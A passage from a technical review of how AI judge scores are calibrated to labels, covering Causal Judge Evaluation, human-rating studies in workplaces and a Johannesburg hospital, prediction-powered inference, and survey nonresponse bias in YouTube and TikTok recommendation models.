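| 280 | 0.05 | ±0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | ±0.02 |

A developer who tests four policies needs about 400 labels per policy to detect a shift of 0.05 while keeping the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

Passing with few labels is weak evidence. With 50 labels, an average residual of zero is compatible with an error of 0.08 in either direction, which may be larger than the difference between the policies. A stricter rule is to accept the curve only if the whole margin of error lies within a tolerance chosen in advance. For a tolerance of 0.05, this takes at least 140 labels, even if the average residual is exactly zero.

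If a policy fails, the developer can refit the curve with labels from that policy or rely on the labels alone. The developer can also add the average residual to the estimate, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer refitting because adding the residual corrects only the policy's average.

### The benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested CJE on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered every prompt:

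- Llama 3.3 70B, which supplied the answers for fitting the curve
- the same model with a different random seed
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- the 70B model with a different system prompt
- the 70B model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The "oracle" labels, which served as the truth, came from GPT-5, not people. The benchmark therefore tests whether the statistical method can recover GPT-5's average scores from the cheaper model's scores, not whether it agrees with human ratings, which the next section covers. Both models received the same grading instructions, so any bias they share, such as scoring long answers too highly, would count as quality.

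The table averages over different numbers of prompts and shares of labelled answers. The error and coverage figures leave out the unhelpful policy.

| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order | Typical error (scale of 0 to 1) | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 | 0% |
| Isotonic curve | 91.8% | 0.022 | 85%, or about 95% with the bootstrap |
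| Curve with length | 94.4% | 0.026 | 86%, or about 95% with the bootstrap |

Calibration clearly improved the estimated values. Raw scores were off by about 0.08 with a standard error of only 0.004, so their intervals never contained the true values. Collecting more raw scores would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. Including length improved the ranking but slightly increased the typical error.

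The gain in ranking was smaller, because raw scores already put 90.9% of the pairs in the right order. With all the prompts and labels for 5% of them, CJE reached 99%. The ranking task was also unusual, because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy, which should be easy to place last, and another compared the 70B model with a copy of itself. A method that ordered the other nine pairs correctly and guessed on that one would average 95%.

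Three of the four new policies passed the residual test. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, meaning the curve overestimated its value by that amount. The test can therefore catch a large error, but an error of that size would take only about ten labels to detect if the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.3. The benchmark included no policy that was subtly worse in a way the judge missed, which is the more likely problem in practice.

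The paper gives the unhelpful policy's corrected value as about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the others, but 0.48 is probably the uncorrected value. If 0.31 had already been subtracted, the original estimate would have been 0.79 and the unhelpful policy would have ranked first, so at most 60% of the pairs could have been in the right order.

### When the new policy is much better or worse

A calibration curve can also become inaccurate because the new policy produces more good answers, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and half of the old policy's answers are good. Then 73% of the approved answers and 22% of the rejected ones are good, and these two percentages form the calibration curve.

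Now suppose 70% of a new policy's answers are good. The judge approves 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of them. From that approval rate, the curve predicts that 0.65 × 73% + 0.35 × 22%, or about 55%, are good. The policy has improved by 20 percentage points, but the estimate rises by only 5. This kind of shrinkage could also explain why the surrogate index tended to underestimate effects in the nine trials, though that link is speculative.

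An older correction from epidemiology, designed for imperfect diagnostic tests, avoids this problem:

share of good answers = (share approved − approval rate for bad answers) / (approval rate for good answers − approval rate for bad answers)

Here the older method gives (0.65 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.70, which is correct. It assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas CJE assumes that answers with a given score stay equally good on average. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two methods on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers. When the labelled sample had the same mix of outcomes as the test data, CJE's typical error was 0.004, against 0.061 for the older method. When they changed the share of wins in the labelled sample from about half to 30% or 70%, CJE's estimates were off by 0.14, while the older method's estimates stayed close to the true value.

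A second experiment, on programming problems, shows what can happen when the judge is weak. The labels came from automatic tests of whether the code worked, so they didn't depend on another model's ratings. GPT-4o generated the answers used to fit the curve, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

| Policy | Code that passed the tests | Average residual | Result of the residual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 87.4% | – | Used to fit the curve |
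| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | Near zero | Passed |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | Near zero | Passed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Failed |
| Deliberately buggy | 56.0% | −0.280 | Failed |

Landesberg and Narayan attribute GPT-4o-mini's failure to the model judging its own code, and advise against using a model as its own judge without a residual test. But GPT-4o-mini's residual of 0.065 equals the gap between its pass rate and GPT-4o's, so the converted scores showed no difference between the two. The judge was poor at this task in general, approving working code only about 5 percentage points more often than broken code. A judge that can't tell good code from bad produces an almost flat curve, which predicts the old policy's average for every new policy.

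The two policies that passed were about as good as the one used to fit the curve, so a judge with no information could also have passed. A residual test is therefore more convincing if it includes a policy known to be better or worse than that one.

### Why reweighting old answers failed

A developer who has only the old policy's answers can estimate a new policy's value without generating new answers, by using importance weights to make the old answers resemble the new policy's. Landesberg and Narayan found that this method put only 47% of policy pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing, even after they stabilised the weights, which they had expected to make it work.

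| New policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | Old answers typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The first row uses the same model with a new seed, which should not change the probability of any answer, so the effective sample size should be 100%. It was 26% because the online service returned unreliable probabilities for existing texts.

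The last column measures coverage. An answer counts as typical if its average probability per token falls within the range of the new policy's most typical 90% of answers. Fewer than half of the old answers met this standard for any policy that had really changed. Landesberg and Narayan recommend reweighting only if at least 70% do. They also prove a lower limit on the standard error:

standard error ≥ σ × a / √(b × n) × √(1 + mismatch)

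Here a is the share of the new policy's answers in the typical range, b is the old policy's share, n is the number of answers from the old policy, and σ is the smallest label noise for any answer in that range. The mismatch term measures how differently the two policies spread their answers within the range.

The mismatch term probably accounts for most of the increase in the standard error, although the paper emphasises coverage. For the larger model, the coverage term a/√b is 0.9/√0.19, or about 2, while the paper reports a total increase of 24 times. With the different system prompt, coverage was better, but the increase was 61 times.

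The stabilised weights appeared reliable because they were nearly equal. An effective sample size of 95% means that weights averaging 1 have a standard deviation of only about 0.2. Nearly equal weights return roughly the old policy's average for every new policy, so they give almost no basis for ranking the new policies. The typical error was still only 0.025 because the policies in that calculation were about equally good. The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, described earlier, had a similar weakness because their exponent of 0.001 made almost all the weights equal.

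Exact probabilities wouldn't solve the problem for long answers. In a simulation with exact weights and a moderate change of policy, coverage fell from over 80% for texts of 25 tokens to below 1% for texts of 400. Having the new policy write fresh answers avoids the problem and costs little compared with labelling. Combining fresh answers with reweighted old ones put 94.1% of pairs in the right order, no better than the 94.4% for fresh answers alone.

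### Dividing the budget

Labelling all five policies' answers with GPT-5 would have cost $55. CJE cost $4.05 ($3.50 for judge scores and $0.55 for about 250 labels), a 14-fold saving, but this excludes the cost of the residual tests. At the same price per label, testing four new policies with 280 labels each would add about $2.50 and reduce the saving to about eightfold.

Landesberg and Narayan derive a rule for the share of answers to label if the aim is the narrowest interval for a given budget:

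share to label = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(curve variance / sampling variance)

The variances are per label and per scored answer. In the benchmark, a score cost 0.064 times as much as a label and the variance ratio was 0.45, so the best share of scored answers to label was about 17%, more than three times the 5% labelled in the cheapest setting. If a label cost 1,000 times as much as a score and the variance ratio stayed the same, the best share would be about 2%. When several policies use the same curve, the best share grows in proportion to the square root of the number of policies, because each label then improves several estimates.

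With the same number of labels, labelling a smaller share of a larger prompt set and scoring the rest with the judge gave more precise estimates than labelling a high share of a small set.

### Subgroups, selection and later periods

The residual test checks only a policy's overall average, so errors on different kinds of prompt can cancel out, as in any pooled calibration check. A policy could pass even though the curve overestimates it in every language but English. Testing each group separately would reveal this, but detecting a shift of 0.05 takes 280 labels per group, or 2,800 for ten groups.

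Errors at high scores can also cancel errors at low scores. Best-of-N selection or training against the calibrated scores would disrupt this cancellation, so the resulting policy needs its own test.

The curve can go out of date even if the policy stays the same, for example when a provider updates the judge or users start to expect more. Landesberg and Narayan recommend repeating the test periodically on fresh labels. A developer who tests every month at the 5% level should expect at least one false alarm in almost half of all years, so a single failure is a reason to collect more labels before refitting the curve.

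If the label is a later outcome, such as whether a user still subscribes after six months, the test can't be finished before the release decision. The developer can test the curve on earlier policies whose outcomes are known, but has to assume that it also holds for the new policy.

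## Human ratings of job tasks and hospital diagnoses: how far AI judges can replace people

GPT-5 supplied the labels in the main test of Causal Judge Evaluation, so the results don't show how well a calibrated judge matches people. Two studies from 2026 calibrated AI judges to human ratings. In one, workers rated AI output on tasks from occupations they knew, and in the other, hospital specialists scored AI diagnoses of real patients.

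### Workers' ratings of AI output

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) uses 45,796 ratings from an existing survey of US workers. Each worker chose an occupation in which they reported experience and rated AI responses to tasks from that occupation. On the survey's nine-point scale, 1 means the response needs complete rework, 7 means it is just good enough to use without edits, and 9 means it is of superior quality. Lyu and Thompson count a rating of 7 or higher as acceptable.

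The researchers compared 33 AI judges, based on models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Some judges scored one response at a time, while others saw all the responses to a task together, usually five. Some prompts included worked examples, and some versions of Qwen had extra training on 36,649 of the workers' ratings. The test used 4,501 other ratings, from new workers on new tasks.

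The table shows some of the judges. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

| Judge | Pairs in the workers' order | Average score minus workers' average | Share scored 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one response at a time | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one response at a time | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one response at a time | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |
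| Trained Qwen, one response at a time | 59.6% | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Trained Qwen, all responses together, with examples | 65.8% | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| Regression on the words in the response | 64.3% | −0.05 | 43.5% |
| Workers | – | – | 61.1% |

Most judges could order responses to some extent, and 25 of the 33 got at least 60% of pairs right. But a simple regression on word frequencies, trained on the workers' ratings, did almost as well as the best judge. The judges were much worse at matching the level of the workers' scores. Twenty-nine gave lower scores than the workers on average, and the median judge was 1.18 points too low.

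Ranking accuracy predicted these errors poorly. Opus and the trained Qwen that scored one response at a time ordered pairs about equally well, yet their average scores differed by 4.4 points. Lyu and Thompson also simulated a developer who picks a judge on half of the tasks and uses it on the other half. When the developer picked the judge with the highest ranking accuracy, the judge's estimate of the share of acceptable responses was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Picking the judge that estimated this share most accurately reduced the error to 5.8 points and lowered ranking accuracy by only 1.8 points.

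Showing the trained Qwen all the responses together, with examples, improved its ordering within each set, but the correlation between its average score for an occupation and the workers' average fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The judge seems to have spread its scores by rank within each set, so they contained little information about how good the set was overall. The result held up on a second sample under criteria fixed in advance, although only the trained versions of Qwen showed a clear decline. These correlations would be low even for an excellent judge, because each response has a single rating and the workers' averages for an occupation are very noisy.

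### Right average, wrong share

Lyu and Thompson then calibrated the judges with isotonic regression, which fits the same kind of rising curve that Causal Judge Evaluation uses. They fitted each curve on four-fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest. Calibration almost eliminated the error in the average score, leaving at most 0.003 points for the 32 judges with complete or nearly complete scores. But when they counted the calibrated scores that reached 7, the median error in the acceptable share was still 10.7 percentage points.

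A curve fitted to average ratings predicts averages, which vary less than the ratings themselves. Suppose half of the outputs deserve a 5 and half deserve a 9, and the judge can't tell them apart. The best prediction for every output is then 7. This gets the average exactly right, but if the cutoff for an acceptable output is 7, all the outputs count as acceptable when only half should. If the predictions were 6.9, none would count.

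The occupational data are close to this case. The workers' ratings averaged 6.97, with a standard deviation of 1.94. The best judge's calibrated scores explained 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.57. They were therefore clustered around the average, just below the cutoff of 7. If they were normally distributed, about 48% would reach 7, which is 13 percentage points below the true share.

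A developer who wants to estimate the share of acceptable outputs should calibrate for it directly. Each label then records whether the worker's rating was at least 7, and the curve converts each judge score into the probability that it was. The average of these probabilities is the estimated share. In the example, every output gets a probability of 50%, and the estimate is correct.

| Method | Median error in acceptable share (points) | Largest error (points) |
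|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, counting those of 7 or higher | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Same constant added to every score, then counting | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Intercept and slope, then counting | 11.6 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic curve for the average rating, then counting | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic curve for the probability of 7 or higher | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Same probability for every response, no judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows that matching the overall share of acceptable responses is weak evidence that a judge is useful. Anyone with the workers' ratings can calculate that share and predict it for every response without a judge. To find out whether the judge adds anything, a developer has to test whether its predictions distinguish good responses from bad ones or make an estimate more precise than the human ratings alone would.

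### Diagnoses in a Johannesburg hospital

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compares ten AI models' diagnoses with those made by ward doctors at a large public hospital in South Africa. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. Scoring every model's answer on four scales would have taken more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for the panels, so the team used Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 as judges. The judges compared each answer with the panel's diagnosis and scored it from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the list of alternatives considered at admission, the reasoning, and the patient's safety if doctors acted on the answer.

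To calibrate the judges, the panels scored 330 diagnoses on the same scales, 300 from 23 AI models and 30 from the ward. The team fitted a separate isotonic curve for each judge on each scale, 12 in all.

Before the correction, the judges were about one point stricter than the panels on average. Opus was the strictest judge and o3 the most lenient. The correction removed the average error and brought the three judges much closer together. The ranking stayed the same, with GPT-5.1 first and the ward last. The table uses a composite of the three scales that apply to both the models and the ward.

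| Source of the diagnoses | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, the best model | 3.35 | 4.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, the lowest-scoring model | 2.87 | 3.76 |
| Hospital ward | 2.50 | 3.57 |

The gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward shrank from 0.85 points to 0.44. By the team's measure, the spread from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues explain that the correction raises every score while the maximum stays at 5, which squeezes the scores together. This ceiling is probably only part of the reason. As in the occupational study, a curve that predicts average ratings flattens when the judge's scores track those ratings imperfectly. The smaller gap is right if ward and model diagnoses with the same judge score would get the same panel score on average. This is hard to check because the panels scored only 30 ward diagnoses.

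The compression matters most for dangerous mistakes. With raw scores, 10% to 18% of each model's diagnoses fell below a safety cutoff of 2, compared with 20% to 23% of the ward's. With calibrated scores and a cutoff of 2.5, at most 2% fell below the cutoff for every model and for the ward. But error rates in the companion paper by Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, imply that the panels themselves gave a safety score of 1 or 2 to about 95 of the 330 diagnoses, or 29%.

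The two sets of diagnoses differ, and the panels scored some older models. The study is also inconsistent about whether its cutoffs apply to the safety score or to the composite. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a drop from 29% to 2%. Calibrated averages are unsuited to counting rare, extreme ratings, and a curve for the probability of a rating of 1 or 2 would work better.

The raw judges were fairly good at identifying unsafe diagnoses. Among the diagnoses that the human panels scored 1 or 2 for safety, the judges' average score was at least three points higher in only 4.2% of cases. The rate for a second set of human panels was 16.7%, but they re-scored only 30 diagnoses, so that figure depends on one or two cases. The judges' strictness also lowers their rate, because a judge that rarely gives high scores will rarely rate a dangerous diagnosis as safe.

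The panels were sometimes wrong too. Senior specialists re-examined the 20 cases in which the models and the panel disagreed most, and they could see both sets of diagnoses. When the team used the senior specialists' diagnoses as the reference, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels. Cases chosen for disagreement are unusual, but these show that a judge calibrated to a panel can reproduce the panel's mistakes.

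### How many human ratings a judge can save

A developer with a few hundred human ratings could simply average them and ignore the judge. The judge is worth using for this purpose only if it makes the average more precise. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023, combines the two:

estimate = average prediction on unlabelled items + average residual on labelled items

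The bias-corrected estimate in Causal Judge Evaluation has the same structure. Suppose a judge's scores average 6.2 on 5,000 unlabelled answers, and human ratings average 0.5 higher than the judge's scores on 200 labelled answers. The corrected estimate is then 6.2 + 0.5 = 6.7.

The basic version can be worse than using no judge, because a poor judge adds noise to the residuals. A weight w on the predictions solves this:

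estimate = w × average prediction on unlabelled items + average of (rating − w × prediction) on labelled items

With w = 0, this is the plain average of the human ratings, and with w = 1, it is the basic version. If unlabelled items are plentiful, the first term hardly varies, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the n labelled items:

variance = (s² − 2w × r × s × p + w² × p²) / n

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratings, p that of the predictions, and r the correlation between them. The variance is lowest when w = r × s / p, where it equals

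s² × (1 − r²) / n

An estimate from the human ratings alone has a variance of s² / n, so the variance can fall by at most a fraction r². With a correlation of r = 0.5, that is a 25% reduction. The confidence interval is then 13% narrower, because its width is proportional to the square root of the variance and √0.75 ≈ 0.87.

| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Reduction in interval width | Ratings needed without a judge to match 100 with one |
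|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 2% | 104 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 526 |

The weight matters a good deal. If predictions and ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the basic version with w = 1 doesn't reduce the variance. With a correlation of 0.3, it raises the variance by 40%. The variance also falls less when unlabelled items are limited. With three unlabelled items for every labelled one, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by 19%, compared with 25% when unlabelled items are unlimited.

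Well before AI judges, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used the same statistical idea in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* to combine human ratings with older automatic metrics. This reduced the cost of evaluating summaries and answers to questions by only 7% to 13%. They found that weak metrics and noisy human ratings both limited the savings. A better judge fixes only the first problem, because no judge can predict which of several disagreeing raters happened to rate an item.

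#### What the judges saved in practice

In the occupational study, the best calibrated judge's correlation with individual ratings was about 0.29, so the confidence interval could shrink by at most 4.3%. Lyu and Thompson simulated the method with labels for 5% to 50% of the tasks. The estimates varied about as much as they did with human ratings alone, and the confidence intervals were 2% to 12% wider. Part of the extra width allows for error in the calibration curve, which they had to fit to the same small set of labels. They also tried raw judge scores, which need no curve. The spread of the estimates ranged from 4% smaller to 2% larger than without a judge when the weight on the scores was fitted, and was up to 80% larger when the weight was 1.

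The residual correction removed nearly all of the bias in the simulation. The three AI judges had average errors of between 0.65 and 1.41 points before correction, and the corrected estimates were off by no more than 0.013. But the average of a random sample of human ratings is also unbiased, so a developer who already has such a sample gains nothing from this reduction in bias.

AI judges would probably have reduced the need for human ratings more in the hospital study than in the occupational one. The three hospital judges' combined scores had a rank correlation with the panels' scores of 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.52 for safety. If the ordinary correlations were similar, the intervals could be up to 27% narrower for diagnosis and up to 15% narrower for safety. For diagnosis, 100 panel scores combined with the judges' scores would then give an estimate about as precise as 186 panel scores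 alone. The hospital judges had an expert's answer to compare with, whereas the occupational judges had to decide for themselves what a good response looked like.

The 14-fold saving in Causal Judge Evaluation is much larger than these savings, but it is measured against the cost of labelling every answer. A developer can avoid most of that cost without a judge by labelling a random sample. The judge adds precision for the same number of labels, and that gain is likely to be larger when another AI model supplies the labels under the same instructions.

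#### Grading a model that is as good as the judge

Developers most need to evaluate the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. The most useful judge with this accuracy rejects every wrong answer, which is 10% of the total. All its mistakes are rejections of correct answers, which make up another 10% of the total, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so it can save at most 44% of the labels. If the model and the judge improve at the same rate, the saving approaches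 50% but never reaches it.

The limit assumes that the judge's errors are distributed in the most favorable way. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save nothing.

### Proposals for AI safety research

AI judges are least useful where they hardly agree with people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. A judge that could do this might help automate safety research, much of which has no answer key.

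Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety problems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgments that a researcher had revised after discussion and held with strong confidence.

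The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. The team estimates that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about 10 points, so the benchmark can't distinguish most of the models from one another or from chance.

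Some of the errors were systematic. Changing the order of two proposals moved some models' predictions by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which researchers had been instructed not to focus on. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

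The human ratings are also open to doubt. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the published schedule. The commenter objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. More careful researchers might agree with each other more often, but it's unclear whether they would agree more with the models.

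At 60% accuracy, a judge would save very few human ratings. Suppose a developer wants to know how often researchers prefer one model's proposals to another's, and the true answer is close to half. If the judge errs equally in both directions, its correlation with the researchers' choices is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so it reduces the variance of the estimate by 4%. A second researcher who agreed with those choices 77% of the time would reduce it by 29%.

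Strong results on other tasks did not predict agreement with the researchers. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark is too small to show that either is a worse judge than Fable 5, but a developer who replaces an old judge with either one has no reason to expect better agreement with the researchers.

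## YouTube: predicting survey answers for viewers who were not asked

YouTube recommends videos partly by predicting how viewers would rate them. The model that makes these predictions is a value estimator, which YouTube trains on answers from viewers who respond to surveys and then applies to all viewers.

Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice-president of engineering, gave the fullest public account in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The company learned in 2011 that people often clicked on videos that turned out not to be what they wanted. In 2012 it added watchtime, the time people spend watching, to its recommendation signals, and views immediately fell by 20%. But watchtime also includes hours that people regret. Goodrow's example is staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language.

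### Valued watchtime

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. Valued watchtime counts only the time viewers spend on videos they give four or five stars. Someone who spends 60 minutes on two-star videos and 20 minutes on a five-star video has 80 minutes of watchtime but only 20 minutes of valued watchtime.

Most viewing gets no rating, so the model has to fill the gaps. A simple way to use its predictions would be

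expected valued watchtime = expected minutes watched × probability of four or five stars

Suppose a video's score is the number of minutes people watch it multiplied by the chance of a high rating. A video watched for 15 minutes, with a 40% chance, scores 6. One watched for 10 minutes, with an 80% chance, scores 8 and ranks higher. This formula is only an illustration, because YouTube has not published its own. Goodrow describes survey answers as one signal among several, including clicks, shares and likes. Other models, trained on human evaluators' judgments of quality, can override all of these signals. For example, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube doesn't want to recommend it.

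The difference between watchtime and valued watchtime depends on how freely viewers give low ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, several of whom said it was hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If 90% of viewing time would earn four or five stars, valued watchtime leaves out only a tenth of watchtime. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly favourable answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

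YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and compares the model's predictions with them. Goodrow's post gives no results from this comparison, such as an error rate or calibration curve, and doesn't disclose what share of viewers reply or how much weight the predictions carry. YouTube's current help pages are no more specific. One lists satisfaction surveys among the main signals, and another names long-term viewer satisfaction as a goal. YouTube has also told creators that it doesn't share survey results with them because single videos often get too few answers, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*.

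In February 2026, Goodrow testified in a trial over social media addiction that YouTube is designed to give people value rather than to maximise viewing time, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The plaintiff's lawyer pointed to the company's earlier goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. The missing error rates for the survey model would help outsiders judge how well YouTube can measure the value it says it aims for.

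### What the withheld answers can verify

The withheld answers show whether the model can predict new ratings from the kind of people who reply. They can reveal overfitting, as well as errors that develop over time, since new surveys keep arriving about videos the current system recommended. Many of the reward models in earlier sections never had such a check, because their developers tested them only on an older policy's outputs.

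Survey answers can't show whether the predictions are right for viewers who don't reply. If half of 10,000 surveyed viewers are satisfied, and satisfied viewers are three times as likely to reply, about 75% of the replies will come from satisfied viewers.

| Viewers | Number | Reply rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 5,000 | 3% | 150 |
| Dissatisfied | 5,000 | 1% | 50 |

Of the 200 replies, 150 are favourable, or 75%. A model trained on some of these replies will predict 75% and match the withheld replies, but only 50% of all viewers are actually satisfied. Sending out more surveys won't help, because a million replies would still be 75% favourable. Without some assumption about the other 98% of viewers, we can conclude from the replies only that between 1.5% and 99.5% of all viewers are satisfied.

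The size of the distortion follows from a simple formula, where the odds are the number of satisfied viewers for each dissatisfied one:

odds among replies = true odds × (reply rate of the satisfied / reply rate of the dissatisfied)

Here the true odds are 1 and the ratio of reply rates is 3, so the odds among the replies are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Subtracting log 3 from every prediction's log-odds, the intercept correction from the first section, would correct the model exactly, but the ratio can't be estimated from the replies alone.

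If satisfied viewers were more likely to reply than dissatisfied ones by the same ratio for every video, the predictions would be too high but would still rank the videos correctly. When the ratio varies, a worse video can rank above a better one. Suppose one video satisfies 60% of its viewers and all of them are equally likely to reply, so 60% of its replies are favourable. Another satisfies 50%, but its satisfied viewers are three times as likely to reply as the rest, so 75% of its replies are favourable. Thumbs-up ratings in chatbots, which the next section covers, also depend on who chooses to give them.

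### Weighting the replies

The usual remedy gives more weight to replies from people who seldom reply. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, tested it on a large Google recommendation system that they don't name. About 2% of its surveys got a reply, and reply rates rose with satisfaction. The team trained one network to predict both the rating and the chance of a reply, and weighted each rating by

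weight = 1 / probability of a reply

Suppose half of all viewers watch often and the rest watch occasionally, and that 80% of the frequent viewers and 20% of the occasional viewers are satisfied. Frequent viewers reply 3% of the time and occasional viewers 1%, whether or not they are satisfied. Among 10,000 viewers, the frequent ones send 150 replies, 120 of them favourable, and the occasional ones send 50, 10 of them favourable. The unweighted favourable share is 130 out of 200, or 65%. Weighting each reply by the inverse of its group's reply rate gives (120 / 0.03 + 10 / 0.01) / 10,000 = 50%, which is the true share of satisfied viewers.

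The weighting works only if viewers with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to reply whether they are satisfied or not. Everyone must also have some chance of replying, and the estimates of that chance must be accurate. In the earlier example, whether viewers replied depended on their satisfaction. If the recorded characteristics didn't distinguish satisfied viewers from dissatisfied ones, the network would estimate a 2% chance of replying for everyone, all the weights would be equal, and the satisfaction estimate would stay at 75%.

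As with the reweighted reward models, the weights help mainly when a model can't fit every group equally well. A model given each person's viewing frequency would learn from the unweighted replies to predict 80% for frequent viewers and 20% for occasional ones, and its average prediction over all viewers would be 50%.

Google's team capped the weights to keep the results stable and accepted some remaining bias. In the example, limiting the larger weight to twice the smaller one would leave the estimate at 56%. The method still improved recommendations in a live test. Unsatisfying engagement fell in almost every group of users, with the largest drop among those who rarely replied to surveys, but it rose slightly among those who replied most.

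TikTok has published calibration figures, which YouTube's account lacks. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, trained a model to predict whether viewers would say in a survey that they disliked a video or found it sexual or inappropriate. The table shows how far the average prediction was above or below the observed frequency, as a percentage of that frequency.

| Survey answer | All replies, unweighted | All replies, weighted | Least likely repliers, unweighted | Least likely repliers, weighted |
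|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked | +6% | −5% | −7% | −2% |
| Sexual | +15% | +2% | −74% | −46% |
| Inappropriate | +8% | −3% | +57% | −30% |

With weighting, the model's average prediction for sexual content was almost right overall. But among the quarter of cases in which a reply was least likely, it predicted only about half as many complaints as people made. Yu and colleagues don't report how many replies this group contained, so chance may account for part of the error. The figures also come only from people who replied, and the model could be further off for those who never do.

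### Following up the people who did not reply

A more direct remedy is to choose a random sample of non-responders and try harder to get their answers, for example with a payment or a shorter question. In the first example, 4,850 of the 9,800 non-responders are satisfied, or 49.5%. If a random 400 of them all answer, the developer can estimate this share to within about 5 percentage points and combine it with the original replies:

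0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 49.5% = 50%

The follow-up assumes that nearly everyone in the sample answers, and that the payment, pressure or delay doesn't change what they say. If only 60% of the satisfied and 40% of the dissatisfied answer, the estimate will be about 60%, which is still much closer to the true 50% than 75% is. Christakopoulou and colleagues note that requiring every user to reply would remove the bias, but frequent interruptions would annoy the users whose satisfaction the platform is trying to measure. A small follow-up sample would be enough to test the weighting.

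### Effects on satisfaction and retention

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used surveys about single items, such as a post or video. One reported that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Predictions this weak can still be useful to a system that chooses from a very large number of items.

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Some of their other surveys did not, and the result depended on the wording and how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

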